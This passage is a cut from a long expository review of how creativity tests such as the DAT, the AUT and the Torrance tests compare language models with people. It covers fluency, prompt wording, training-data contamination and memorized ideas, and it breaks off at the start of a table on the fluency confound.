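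The DAT's correlations with the writing benchmarks depend partly on how the DAT is scored. The figures in the table average the results from three sets of word vectors. With only GloVe, the set researchers normally use for the DAT, all three correlations were significant before the correction for general ability, but only one was afterwards. Language models also judged two of the three writing benchmarks, and they may have a common bias towards wide-ranging vocabulary that human readers don't have. The third benchmark, which is based on users' choices, avoids this problem, and it had the weakest correlation.

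The DAT did not predict how much a model varies its answers when asked the same question again. A model can list ten words that are very different from one another, then repeat many of them on the next list. GPT-5.4, the top scorer, used "quasar" in 39 of 40 lists at one temperature. Schapiro and colleagues call this pattern "jagged creativity". With only 25 to 27 models, they could have missed a modest link, though the estimates after the correction are close to zero.

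### The link with creativity in people

One argument for the DAT is that it correlates with other creativity measures in people. According to Schapiro and colleagues, its correlations with the AUT in the original research ranged from about .32 to .51, so the two tests share roughly 10% to 26% of their variation. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues note that people with high DAT scores also tend to do better on puzzles that need insight or analysis.

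The link with creative achievement is less direct. Schapiro and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which AUT scores correlated at only .17 to .22 with people's reports of their own achievements. McGill University's *Measuring creativity, one word at a time* (2021), which announced the test, says it measures "one aspect of creative potential".

These correlations may depend on how people do the test. People have to search their memories and resist the obvious next word, and that effort may also help them find unusual uses for a brick. The program that picks the farthest noun gets a higher score without doing either. Chen and Ding reply that language models learn from human writing and so pick up similar associations between words. In their tests, models did give more closely related words when the prompt only asked for ten nouns. Having similar associations makes the DAT more meaningful for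 a language model than for a random word picker, but it doesn't show that models overcome those associations the way people do.

The strongest evidence that DAT scores are meaningful for models is therefore their correlation with the models' writing. This supports using the DAT to compare models with each other, but not to conclude that a model is more creative than a person it outscores, because the same score could reflect different abilities in each. For example, Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat the average person on the DAT, but haikus and film synopses by people covered a wider range of meanings than GPT-4's. The human writers probably had more writing practice than the average DAT participant, so this comparison isn't fair either. A better test would give the DAT and a writing task to the same people and models.

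## What decides how many ideas a model produces?

Everyone who takes the DAT gives ten words, but people taking the AUT or the Torrance tests can usually keep listing ideas until time runs out, and their fluency score is the number of ideas they list. That number depends on time, recall, typing speed and effort for a person, but mainly on the number specified in the prompt for a model. If the prompt gives no number, it depends on the answer length that is typical for the model after training. Fluency scores therefore measure different things in people and models.

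### What limits a person's list

The people Hubert and colleagues tested gave about seven valid uses for an object in three minutes, or one every 26 seconds. Typing a use such as "doorstop" takes a second or two, so they probably spent most of that time thinking.

Typing speed still matters when people are in a hurry. Researchers have known since the early 1990s that they should adjust divergent-thinking scores for writing or typing speed, according to *Typing Speed as a Confounding Variable and the Measurement of Quality* (Forthmann, Holling and colleagues, 2017). The paper's first study found mixed evidence that typing speed has a direct effect.

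A short time limit also makes people's ideas less creative. In *Are Speedy Brains Needed when Divergent Thinking is Speeded—or Unspeeded?* (2018), people had two minutes for some tasks and eight for others, and were told to be creative in both. Their ideas were 1.64 standard deviations less creative under the two-minute limit. People with greater mental speed did slightly better in both conditions (correlations of .21 and .25).

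The answer form sometimes limits the number of ideas. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) draws on answers from 109 people who could give up to six uses for each of five objects, or 30 in total. The median person gave 30, so at least half of them filled every space. Together they gave 3,047 of a possible 3,270 ideas. Their average of 5.6 ideas per object is therefore a poor measure of how many they could have thought of.

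### What sets the length of a model's list

A model stops writing when it predicts that the answer is complete, and it learns during tuning how long a complete answer usually is. A three-minute limit doesn't restrict it, because it can write a hundred short ideas in well under that time. Its main hard limit is the maximum answer length, which is far longer than a typical AUT list.

If the prompt specifies a number of ideas, current models usually produce that many. The AUT prompt in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) has a blank for the number of uses and an instruction to avoid repeats. In *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026), GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote one list for each list a person had written, with the same number of uses. People had given 1,739 uses for a brick and 1,686 for a knife, about seven per list. Because the counts were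 matched, a fluency score for GPT-5-mini in that study would only repeat the human one.

When the prompt doesn't set a number of ideas, the count depends on the model. In pilot tests by Koivisto and Grassini, GPT-3.5 always gave ten ideas, GPT-4 gave seven or eight, and the number from Copy.ai varied more. If the researchers had scored fluency without setting a number, GPT-3.5 would have beaten GPT-4, and both would have easily beaten the typical person's three ideas. GPT-3.5's higher score wouldn't show that it was more creative, because ten is a common length for a list.

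### Twelve models and a plastic bottle

Haase and colleagues' experiment with a plastic bottle gives the most detailed evidence on these habits. The standard instruction in their ten prompts asked for "all the original and creative ideas" without giving a number. The table shows eight of the 12 models, with 100 runs per prompt. The third column gives the lowest and highest of the ten prompt averages.

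| Model | Average number of ideas | Range across prompts | Average originality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 157.5 | 42–230 | 3.63 |
| GPT 5.1 | 153.0 | 55–248 | 3.81 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 48.3 | 19–114 | 3.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.7 | 15–76 | 3.70 |
| Qwen 3 235B Thinking | 30.1 | 17–41 | 3.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.7 | 14–28 | 3.45 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.7 | 10–18 | 4.06 |
| Mistral Nemo | 11.3 | 9–14 | 3.44 |

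At the rate of Hubert and colleagues' participants, a person would need over an hour to match GPT 5.1's average list, even without slowing down. But Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest average originality, gave fewer than a tenth as many ideas as GPT 5.1. (The paper says that Gemini gave the fewest ideas of all, but its own results show that Mistral Nemo gave fewer.)

Across all 12 models, the correlation between the average number of ideas and average originality is only about .2, so a model's count is a poor guide to how original its ideas are. The results also don't show a simple trade-off between quantity and quality. GPT 5.1 had the second-longest lists and the second-highest originality, while Mistral Nemo had the shortest lists and nearly the lowest originality.

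Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably shorten a model's list of ideas. Haase and colleagues suggest that models which reason first drop weaker ideas along the way. The "thinking" version of Qwen 3 235B fits this explanation, since it gave 38% fewer ideas than the ordinary version and scored slightly higher for originality. But GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.2, which the researchers also class as reasoning models, wrote by far the longest lists.

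### How much does the wording of the prompt matter?

In the study, the choice of model accounted for 51% of the variation in the number of ideas, differences between runs of the same model with the same prompt for 34%, and the wording of the prompt for 4%. The remaining 11% or so came from particular combinations of model and wording. Wording accounted for 36% of the variation in originality.

Wording matters more than the 4% suggests. Variance is based on squared differences, so a few large differences can dominate it. GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.2 each gave over 100 more ideas than the average model, and together they account for about 80% of the variation between the 12 models' averages. Changes in wording had smaller effects in absolute terms, but these were large relative to the length of most models' lists. The average list had 63 ideas with one rewording of the basic question and 20 with a prompt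 that began by calling the model the most creative person on the planet.

That second prompt shortened the average list for all 12 models compared with the basic question, and so did a prompt that warned against generic ideas and repeated themes. GPT 5.1's average fell from 216 ideas to 55 with the second prompt and 61 with the warning. Both prompts also raised average originality for every model. Asking for better ideas may lead a model to stop sooner, much as people write less when told that quality matters more than quantity.

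Some changes that should not have mattered also had large effects. Adding random spelling mistakes to the basic question raised Qwen 3 235B's average from 66 ideas to 114 and lowered GPT 5.1's from 216 to 149. GPT 5.1 therefore produced more than three times as many ideas as Qwen when the question was spelled correctly, but only about 1.3 times as many when it contained mistakes.

The number of ideas varied widely from run to run, even with the same prompt. The length of GPT 5.1's lists for the basic question had a standard deviation of 132. With one prompt, Qwen 3 235B Thinking averaged 39 ideas with a standard deviation of 137, which is possible only if at least one of its 100 lists had more than 500 entries. A study that ran each model once could easily rank the models in the wrong order.

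These counts measure something different from Torrance's fluency. The software removed empty or badly formatted entries, but nobody checked whether the uses would work or whether an idea repeated an earlier one. The researchers also note that they never directly asked the models for many ideas. Their results show how many ideas models produce by default, not how many they could produce on request.

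### Asking for as many ideas as possible

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a direct request for more ideas in *LLM Discussion*. They had four copies of GPT-3.5, each playing a role such as futurist or environmentalist, discuss a question over five rounds and then write a final list. In one version, they also asked for as many answers as possible in the last round.

The study used the AUT and three other tasks. The Instances Test asks for things that fit a description, such as round things. The Similarities Test asks how two things are alike, and the Scientific Creativity Test includes questions such as how to improve a bicycle. GPT-3.5 also rated the originality of the answers from 1 to 5.

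| Task | Ideas, usual prompt | Ideas, "as many as possible" | Originality, usual prompt | Originality, "as many as possible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUT | 9.19 | 9.38 | 4.44 | 4.40 |
| Instances | 16.88 | 22.06 | 3.65 | 3.65 |
| Similarities | 7.27 | 10.89 | 3.29 | 3.27 |
| Scientific creativity | 5.58 | 7.63 | 3.95 | 3.89 |

A few words in the prompt raised the number of ideas from the same system by 31% to 50% on three of the tasks, but average originality hardly changed on any of them. Two of these increases are uncertain, because another table in the paper swaps the usual counts for the Similarities and Scientific tasks. If that table is right, the count barely rose on the Scientific task and nearly doubled on the Similarities Test.

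On the AUT, the request made almost no difference, probably because the original prompt already contained it. In a discussion of umbrellas that the researchers reproduce, the first prompt asked for "as many creative and diverse uses for Umbrella as possible", and three of the copies each replied with exactly ten. This suggests GPT-3.5 treated "as many as possible" as a request for a list of the usual length.

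Other wording did change GPT-3.5's AUT counts. A single copy averaged 9.0 uses with a plain question. When the researchers told it to take a deep breath and work step by step, the average rose to 16.3. When they gave it a few example answers, the average fell to 5.1. Originality stayed between 3.5 and 3.7 with all three prompts. The step-by-step instruction is unlikely to have given the model more creative ability, yet it raised the fluency score by 81%.

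The scores for flexibility are much less reliable. With the example answers, the automated judge counted 5.1 valid uses on average but 12 categories. Under the usual rules, where each valid idea belongs to one category, there can't be more categories than ideas. The judge's instructions may explain part of this, because they limited the fluency count to unique, relevant and feasible uses but included every category in the answers in the flexibility count. An impossible use could therefore add a category without adding to the number of ideas. The study can't establish whether longer lists covered more kinds of ideas.

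Lu and colleagues conclude that fluency and flexibility are weaker measures of a model's creativity than originality and elaboration, because models can easily write many answers. Their results support this for fluency, but those results come from one older model, scored by an automated judge.

### GPT-4 on the Torrance tests

The best-known fluency result for a model comes from *The originality of machines* (Guzik, Byrge and Gilde, 2023). The researchers gave the six activities of the verbal TTCT to GPT-4, in eight separate sessions, and to 24 American undergraduates. Assistants copied GPT-4's answers out by hand, and scorers at Scholastic Testing Service, which publishes the test, marked all 32 sets without knowing which were GPT-4's. The study also compared the scores with those of 2,718 students at college level or above.

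| Score | GPT-4, average percentile (range) | Undergraduates, average percentile (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 99 (99–99) | 61.2 (3–99) |
| Originality | 99 (99–99) | 59.3 (5–99) |
| Flexibility | 97.1 (93–99) | 56.8 (1–97) |

All eight GPT-4 sessions scored in the top 1% for fluency and originality. For flexibility, GPT-4 scored far above the average student, but its average was at the 97th percentile. The University of Montana's *UM Research* (2023) gives the same figure and adds that some of the students also reached the top 1% for originality. Two later accounts treat flexibility differently, and both are correct. An overview by Domanti and colleagues says that GPT-4 beat people on all three scores, while *Artificial Intelligence and the creative process*, by Byrge, Guzik and Gilde, mentions only fluency and originality when describing the top 1% result.

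On individual activities, GPT-4's lead was also clearer in fluency (the number of ideas) than in flexibility (the number of categories). It scored significantly higher than the students for fluency and originality on all six activities. For flexibility, neither of the two statistical tests the researchers used showed a significant difference on guessing causes, guessing consequences or improving a product. With only eight sessions and 24 students, the study could have missed a modest lead on those three.

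The fluency percentile is hard to interpret because GPT-4 had no time limit. The students had the standard time for each activity and wrote by hand. The researchers reasoned that GPT-4 writes too fast for a time limit to matter, so they used the test's maximum number of answers as the limit instead. The maximum was 50 for unusual uses and between 25 and 32 for the other activities. In Torrance's early booklets, people had ten minutes for unusual uses, so they would have needed a new use every 12 seconds to reach 50.

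Torrance's norms don't apply to people who get extra time, so they are a poor guide to a model that has no time limit. GPT-4's score at the 99th percentile means that it wrote more valid answers than nearly all students wrote in a few minutes. No score from this test could show that GPT-4 would have more ideas than a student with unlimited time.

A longer list can also raise the originality percentile, because Torrance's method adds up points for rare answers. The share of answers judged original is a better measure, because a longer list does not automatically raise it. In the "Just Suppose" activity, which asks what would happen in an impossible situation, scorers judged 95% of GPT-4's answers original, compared with 24% of the students'.

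### Leaving fluency out

Some researchers have stopped scoring fluency when they compare people with models. *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models* (Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu, 2025) presents a test of creative language taken by 24 students, who spoke English as a second language, and 24 models. In one task, they invented a word for someone who relies completely on chatbots. In another, they made up a name for angry small dogs, such as "fur missiles". Each student and model gave exactly three answers of up to five words to each question.

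The researchers argue that a fluency score would favour the models unfairly. They expect a model to give exactly the number of answers requested, however large, while a person's total would depend more on motivation than on ability. They also say that people seemed not to try their hardest to reach the ten-answer maximum in an earlier version of the test.

That last point is hard to check. In *Testing Language Creativity of Large Language Models and Humans*, Dinu and Florescu (2025) say that the earlier test always asked for three answers and that they left out fluency for this reason. The problem with ten answers may have come from a different version of the test. Even with three answers per question, people had to write 117 answers and reported spending about two and a half hours, so effort could easily have been a problem.

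The later test fixed the number of answers, and the models still averaged 0.52 overall on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.48 for the students. This lead can't come from the models having written more answers. They scored significantly higher for originality and flexibility, but not for elaboration. The small overall lead is not strong evidence that the models were better, because Ocsai did all the scoring and may favour machine-written text.

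Guilford included quantity in his definition of divergent production, so a test that doesn't score fluency leaves out part of what he wanted to measure. Fluency can be useful for comparing people who take the test under the same conditions, because they face similar limits. The case against it is strongest when people have three minutes to answer and the model is limited only by the number of ideas the prompt requests.

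### Does a long list still show ability?

An idea counts toward the fluency score only if it answers the question and differs from the others on the list. Guzik and colleagues point out that the Torrance scorers accept only relevant answers. A program that produced random phrases would score close to zero, however many it wrote. GPT-4's fluency score therefore shows that it can find many acceptable answers to an unfamiliar question, which earlier computer programs could not do.

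This is a good reason not to dismiss the count entirely, but acceptable answers can be very ordinary. Growing basil in a plastic bottle and growing mint in one would both work, and a lenient scorer might count them as two ideas. The number of ideas in a long list therefore doesn't measure how much they differ.

Long lists are also harder to score consistently. Torrance's teachers agreed almost perfectly with his trained scorers on fluency. When Lu and colleagues recruited people online to count the valid ideas in models' answers, each person's counts correlated with the average of the others' at only .37. That figure is Kendall's tau, which usually gives lower values than the correlation Torrance reported, but the choice of measure is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The online raters probably disagreed about what counted as a separate, workable use.

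None of the studies here let both people and models continue until they ran out of ideas, which researchers would have to do to compare how many each can produce. They could give people several sessions and pay them for each new valid idea, and keep asking a model for more until most of its additions were invalid or repeated. The counts would then depend less on the time limit or on the model's usual list length.

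For practical purposes, it may not matter why a model's list is long. Someone naming a product or looking for uses for factory waste wants good options, and a model can supply a hundred in the time a person needs for a few. Forthmann, in *Disentangling Quantity and Quality in the Assessment of Creative Productions*, notes that whether quantity leads to quality also matters in practice for brainstorming and scientific work. A longer list is more likely to contain an excellent idea if the later entries are not much worse than the first.

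People can also use a model to lengthen their own lists. In data analysed for *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, 100 people working with GPT-4 gave an average of 10.7 uses for a fork, while 193 people working alone gave 6.8. The researchers collected data from the two groups separately, so differences in the people or the procedure could explain some of the gap.

Someone still has to choose from the list. At ten seconds per idea, reading GPT 5.1's average list of 153 ideas would take about 25 minutes, and testing even a few of them could take days. Gemini 3 Pro's 14 ideas would take just over two minutes to read and were more original on average. The extra ideas only add work unless the longer list contains a better idea than any in the shorter one.

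## Does stored training text give models an unfair advantage?

Training text almost certainly helps models list more acceptable uses for an object, but the evidence doesn't show how much. Developers train models on far more writing than a person could read in a lifetime, including craft articles, repair guides and studies of the tests. This text probably raises fluency more than originality. Whether the advantage is unfair depends on the purpose of the comparison.

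### Breadth, contamination and retrieval

People who object to models' stored knowledge may be making any of three claims.

| Claim | What it says | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Training text describes more uses for an object than any one person knows | Models do well on any familiar object, whether or not it is a common test item |
| Contamination | Training text includes the test items and answers to them | Models do worse on new items |
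| Retrieval | Models reproduce existing ideas instead of forming new ones | Researchers can trace the ideas to existing text |

One claim can be true without the others. A model whose training text contained no creativity tests could still take all its uses for a tin can from craft websites. It's also possible for a model trained on hundreds of published answers for a brick to combine them into something new.

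### Why stored knowledge raises fluency most

Common uses add one point each to fluency but little or nothing to originality. Suppose training text gives a model 20 extra uses for a brick. On Torrance's scale, 16 of them might be too common to earn originality points, three might earn one point each and one might earn two. The model's fluency score would rise by 20 and its originality score by 5.

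Stored text can still raise a model's originality score. Torrance's scale measures how rare an answer is among test-takers. Thousands of websites might describe a use that hardly anyone thinks of in three minutes, and a model that reproduced it would earn full points. Human raters who had seen the idea before would probably score it lower.

When researchers match the number of ideas, stored knowledge can't raise fluency, so any advantage must come from which ideas the model gives. Koivisto and Grassini expected such an advantage because a chatbot's large memory might help it reach concepts only remotely related to the object. Their results only partly fit this expectation, because semantic distance doesn't explain why raters preferred GPT-4 to the other chatbots. Koivisto and Grassini suggest that GPT-4 may combine concepts in more surprising ways.

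### People recall uses too

Koivisto and Grassini concede that chatbots may simply retrieve ideas from stored data. They add that people may do the same with ideas they have come across.

Benedek, Jauk and colleagues (2014), in *To create or to recall?*, measured how often people do this. They gave 35 young adults the AUT in a brain scanner, with one minute for each of 15 objects. Immediately afterwards, the participants marked each of their ideas as old (remembered) or new (first thought of during the test). The researchers' examples for a car tyre were making a swing (old) and using it as a picture frame (new).

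People gave an average of 48 old ideas from memory and 37 new ones. The old ideas came faster, after an average of 6.7 seconds versus 8.7 for the new ones. Three raters who didn't know which ideas were old found the new ones much more creative (d = 1.46). Memory therefore contributed more to the number of ideas than to their quality, as expected from the argument about fluency.

These figures depend on people knowing where their ideas came from, and someone may forget having seen an idea before. The researchers also left out three people who gave fewer than 15 ideas of either kind, so the balance could differ in a wider group.

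A study by Gilhooly and colleagues found a similar pattern by having people describe their thoughts aloud as they took the AUT. According to *Alternative Object Use in Adults and Children*, their first uses came from memory, and the more novel ones came later, from strategies such as mentally taking the object apart or starting from one of its properties. In *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?*, Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) also describe a shift from memory to more abstract strategies. *Use or Consequences* describes an early study that plotted how people's lists of uses grew over time alongside results from a pure recall task, in which people named members of a category and gradually slowed down.

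Time limits affect how much of a person's list comes from memory. In the study by Benedek and colleagues, old ideas dominated the first 15 seconds. Koivisto and Grassini allowed 30 seconds for each object, so many of the human answers in their comparison were probably recalled as well.

### Have models seen the tests?

Test items are easy to find in published work, and researchers keep reusing them. Haase and colleagues took the objects for their 2025 test from earlier studies, one from 1960. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, from October 2026, still uses a brick and a knife. Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues say in *CREATE* (2026) that models have often processed standard test items during training, while human participants usually haven't seen them.

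The most direct evidence comes from Stevenson and colleagues, who also gave GPT-3 the Remote Associates Test and puzzles that need a sudden insight. Some of its answers seemed to come word for word from journal articles or test manuals. The researchers concluded that many creativity tests were probably in its training data.

The study reported no copied answers on the AUT, where GPT-3 scored lower than students for originality. Contamination may matter less on that test. A model can solve a puzzle with one correct answer by reproducing that answer, but there is no single correct list of uses for a brick. Reproducing a published list would guarantee valid answers and so raise the model's fluency score, but many of those answers would be common.

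*GenPT* (2026) shows how researchers could look for contamination more systematically. It examines projective tests, in which people interpret ambiguous pictures. The researchers asked models that can process images to identify the test, give stories or interpretations like the standard ones, and explain how the test works. They found strong evidence of contamination with all three kinds of question.

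Researchers could ask similar questions about the AUT, but a model could recognize the test without having stored answers to it, just as a psychology graduate could name the test that uses a brick and explain the scoring without remembering anyone's list. To find out whether a model had stored published answers, researchers would need to adapt the second kind of question to ask for them.

### Unfamiliar objects and new questions

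A good test of contamination would compare scores on stock objects with scores on equally familiar objects that don't appear in published tests. If models did worse on the new objects and people didn't, contamination would be the likely cause. If models did equally well on both, breadth would be a better explanation.

Invented objects, such as a palm-sized disc that becomes sticky when wet, would reduce the advantage of breadth too. No website lists uses for such a disc, although general knowledge about sticky things would still help. Koivisto and Grassini call for tests like this, for which no earlier ideas exist. The AUT comparisons described so far all used ordinary objects.

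In *Assessing and Understanding Creativity in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave six models 700 questions based on the Torrance tests, 100 for each of seven tasks. GPT-4 wrote the questions from a few examples, and people checked them. On unusual uses, every model averaged at least 4.86 out of 5 for fluency. Since 100 questions must go well beyond the usual brick and paperclip, these scores are partial evidence of broad ability rather than contamination from a few stock items. But GPT-4 also scored the answers, and because the scores were so close to the maximum, the test could have missed a modest drop on less common objects.

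The product-design study described earlier used random pairings, such as a backpack and a cactus, that few texts are likely to have discussed. The best models still had more original ideas than people, so they probably did not rely on memorized answers, though they could draw on stored knowledge about backpacks and cacti separately.

However, the review *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (2024) lists an older study by Yiu and colleagues in which two models from the GPT-3.5 period did worse than people at selecting tools in novel situations. Selecting a tool doesn't require listing ideas, so the result is weak evidence about fluency, and those models are long out of date.

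*CreativityBench* (2026) tests whether models can work out uses for themselves. To reach a goal, a model must infer what an object's parts and their physical properties make possible. A stored list of common uses should help less here than on an ordinary AUT question.

### Association tests that avoid stock answers

Qiu and Hu (2025), in *Deep Associations, High Creativity*, tried to reduce contamination with a test called PACE. A model gives three associations for a starting word, then builds a separate 20-word chain from each. Software measures how far apart in meaning the words in the chains are. The full test has 110 starting words. Fluency can't affect the score because every chain has the same length.

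The researchers tested 30 models. The models' ranks on PACE correlated at .74 with their ranks for creative writing, which were based on users' votes. The correlation with a difficult multiple-choice exam was lower, at .51, so PACE probably measures more than general ability.

Qiu and Hu compared the models with people using chains from a 2019 study by Gray and colleagues. Leading models scored about the same as a representative group of American adults (p = .52), while professional actors scored higher than the models. The best human score was .85 and the best model score was .83. The lowest scores were much further apart, at .35 for people and .69 for models.

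On PACE, the models lack their usual lead over the average person, as the contamination claim would predict. But PACE is a different task from the AUT, so the missing lead may have another cause. Qiu and Hu also had to reuse the starting words from the earlier human research for this comparison, so those items weren't new. They didn't compare the models' results on published and unpublished words.

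Wadhwa and colleagues ask models for connections between real people, genes and chemicals instead of asking about everyday objects. One of their 931 questions is what connects the racing driver Sebastian Vettel with someone who has been Kelly Piquet's partner. One answer is that Vettel drove for the same team as Max Verstappen, her partner. A model gets credit for connections that are true, specific and different from one another. Being someone's stepdaughter, for example, is more specific than being from the same country.

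Stronger models generally scored higher, but no single model found all the good connections, and longer reasoning didn't always help. These results suggest that storing facts isn't enough, because a model also has to find useful connections between them.

Memorized answers are less useful on this test, but broad knowledge still helps. Few people know enough about both genetics and motor racing to compete with models, so the test would be a particularly unfair way to compare the two.

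### A fuller creative task

In a 2025 study in the *Journal of Creativity*, Byrge and colleagues entered GPT-4o in a problem-solving competition for school pupils instead of asking it for short lists of ideas, partly because the usual prompts for such lists are public and may be in training data. Contestants had to identify challenges in a scenario about AI's future effects, choose one problem, propose and rank solutions, and write an action plan of up to 1,000 words.

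The researchers submitted three unedited GPT-4o entries. Trained evaluators scored these alongside entries from 68 teams in grades 7 to 9, without knowing that any came from a model. The pupils had no time limit.

| Score | Pupils (68 teams) | GPT-4o (3 entries) |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness (out of 10) | 4.80 | 8.78 |
| Impact (out of 10) | 4.90 | 8.67 |
| Humaneness (out of 10) | 5.13 | 8.67 |
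| Creative strength (out of 10) | 4.98 | 7.56 |
| Action plan (out of 20) | 9.61 | 17.11 |
| Total (out of 60) | 29.42 | 50.78 |

GPT-4o's entries scored significantly higher on everything except creative strength. Byrge and colleagues suggest that this exception could reveal a weakness in current models.

The study doesn't show that the pupils matched GPT-4o, whose average for creative strength was still 2.58 points higher. The main test gave p = .064, but with only three entries, even a large difference can miss statistical significance. The researchers' additional checks had mixed results, with p = .075 in one and p = .011 in another, and a 95% confidence interval put GPT-4o's lead between 1.26 and 3.97 points.

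The breadth of GPT-4o's training text could explain much of its lead. People have written a great deal about the effects of AI, and the training text covers far more of it than a 13-year-old has read. A team of adults who worked in the field would be a better comparison. Stock answers to AUT questions can't explain these results, and neither can fluency, since the evaluators didn't score the number of ideas.

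### Tracing machine text to the web

If models mainly retrieve ideas, researchers should be able to find the sources. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, searched about 900 million web documents for phrases from novels, poems and speeches. They compared work by professional writers and public figures with text from models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2.

They first calculated the share of words in a text that don't belong to any matching phrase of at least a given length. Suppose eight consecutive words of a 20-word passage appear online and nothing else matches. If the minimum length is five words, 12 of the 20 words are unique, a share of .6. If the minimum is nine, the share is 1. The researchers added up these shares over a range of minimum lengths L:

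Creativity Index = Σ (share of unique words at minimum length L)

The human texts scored 66.2% higher on average. The gap was 52.2% for novels, 31.1% for poems and 115.3% for speeches. When the researchers also counted close paraphrases as matches, the gap for novels grew to 102.5%. Matches for the models' text were also concentrated in fewer documents.

This supports the view that models reuse existing language more than accomplished writers do. It doesn't prove that the models copied particular documents, because many of the matching phrases could appear in several places. The comparison is also weak evidence about ordinary people, whose writing may be less distinctive than a professional's.

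Searching online text for matching words would work badly on AUT answers. A short phrase such as "cat playhouse" is probably online already, whether a person or a chatbot suggests it. The search could also miss the same use described in different words. To trace a use for a box, researchers would need to search for earlier descriptions of the idea, however it was worded.

Later research addresses some of these problems. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) compares a model's output with its training data by meaning instead of by shared phrases. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) uses models whose training data is public, so the researchers could search it directly. One of its three tasks, similar to the AUT, asks models to solve practical problems by using objects in unusual ways.

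That study combines the originality of the wording with a quality rating from a language model. It uses the harmonic mean, which stays low unless both scores are high:

novelty = 2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality)

An answer with an originality of .9 and a quality of .1 scores only .18, although the ordinary average would be .5. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that model text was less novel than human writing, and that methods that made the wording more original also lowered the text's quality.

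Saakyan and colleagues tested whether new wording is a good sign of creativity. They had 26 professional writers judge phrases from *New Yorker* fiction and from passages by models. In about 91% of their ratings of the phrases with the most unusual wording, the writers did not judge the phrase creative, meaning novel, sensible and suited to the context. Creative phrases were rare throughout, so that figure alone is weaker evidence against using new wording as a sign of creativity than it seems. But about a quarter of the creative phrases had less unusual wording than average, including "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers."

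The writers were also less likely to find the models' phrases creative. In a small follow-up with five passages each from GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, the odds of a phrase counting as creative were about half those for human writing. Tracing can identify words a model has reused, but these results show that such words can still express a creative idea.

### Does training text hold originality down?

Some researchers argue that training on existing text limits models' originality. Zhao and colleagues found that the six models they tested generally scored lowest for originality and highest for elaboration. They call this intuitive, since models learn from what people have already written.

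The scores don't establish that cause. On unusual uses, GPT-3.5 averaged 5.00 for fluency and 4.67 for originality, but GPT-4 may have marked originality more strictly than fluency. Without human answers scored the same way, the study can't show that the models were less original than people. The pattern also depended on the task, since all six models scored higher for originality than for fluency when they wrote imaginative stories.

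Originality also rose when the researchers gave the models more detailed instructions or assigned them roles. If training text does limit originality, the models had not reached that limit before these changes.

In a 2026 essay in Beautiful Minds, the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman argues more broadly that AI "just isn't built for rarity". He argues that a model asked for something profound combines phrases that people have often used to sound profound. He asked Claude for the most creative sentence it could write and then for the most creative one in human history. The first answer described a childhood in a jar of fireflies, and the second described a lonely universe writing itself into being. Kaufman found both clichéd and the second worse.

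His evidence is a few prompts to one chatbot. He didn't give people the same request or ask anyone to judge the sentences without knowing their source. Many people would also struggle to write the most creative sentence in history on demand.

The argument also doesn't show that sentences made of likely words are unoriginal. If each of 20 words had a one-in-two chance of being chosen, the model would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing that exact sentence. Models can therefore produce new sentences from fairly predictable words. Kaufman could reply that a new sentence may still express an old idea, as his examples illustrate.

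Lu, Sclar and colleagues offer more systematic evidence for a handicap, but their evidence concerns a later stage of training, when models are tuned on human preferences. This tuning lowered the models' Creativity Index by 30.1% when the researchers counted only exact matches, and by 8.9% when they also counted paraphrases. This suggests that tuning mainly pushes models towards a common style and affects content less.

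Training could both lengthen a model's list and make exceptional ideas less likely. If it does make them less likely, the effect has not been large enough to stop models from usually scoring above the average person for originality on standard AUT items.

### When is the advantage unfair?

Psychologists use these tests to estimate an ability from a small sample of answers. A pupil who had studied other people's answers to the brick question could get a high score that was a poor guide to how they would handle a new problem. Contamination would make a model's score misleading in the same way.

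Broad knowledge is harder to call unfair, because people also differ in what they know. A builder can probably list more uses for a brick than an accountant, and scorers don't penalise experience. But the gap in knowledge between two people is much smaller than the gap between a person and a model trained on much of the web, so a model's fluency score may mostly reflect how much it knows.

Benedek and colleagues argue that only new ideas result from a genuinely creative act. Applied consistently, this standard would exclude recalled ideas from both people's and models' answers, including more than half of the answers from their own participants. Researchers can at least ask people which ideas they remember, but they have no similarly simple way to check a chatbot's answers, especially when its training data is secret.

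Another view is that only the ideas matter. Koivisto and Grassini point out that the standard definition of creativity doesn't specify the process behind an idea. Byrge and colleagues discuss the psychologist Mark Runco's competing proposal to call AI's output "artificial creativity" because it lacks intention and authenticity. On his view, if a person and a model had the same idea, only the person's would be truly creative. Byrge and colleagues reply that people can also copy intentionally, and that many musicians and employees do creative work at someone else's request.

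The source of an idea matters little to someone who just wants to use it. An inventor seeking a patent has to be more careful, because an idea that is new to the inventor may already be in print.

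## How does the number of ideas distort the other scores, and what corrects for it?

A longer list can score higher for originality and flexibility even when its ideas are no better than those in a shorter one. Some scoring methods add up points across the list, and others use only the best idea, which favours longer lists because they have more ideas to choose from. Psychologists noticed this problem, called the fluency confound, decades before anyone tested a language model. Every correction they have tried has a fault, but collecting the same number of ideas from people and models is usually the safest way to compare them.

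### Three ideas against ten

Suppose a person lists three uses for a brick and a model lists ten, and raters score each idea for originality from 1 to 5. Suppose also that the person and the model are equally good at this, so all 13 ratings come at random from the same bell curve, with an average of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The table shows the expected scores. The last two rows also assume that one idea in ten is rare enough to earn a point, and that the ideas fall at random into ten equally common categories.

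| Score | Person (3 ideas) | Model (10 ideas) |
|---|---|---|
| Total originality | 7.5 | 25 |
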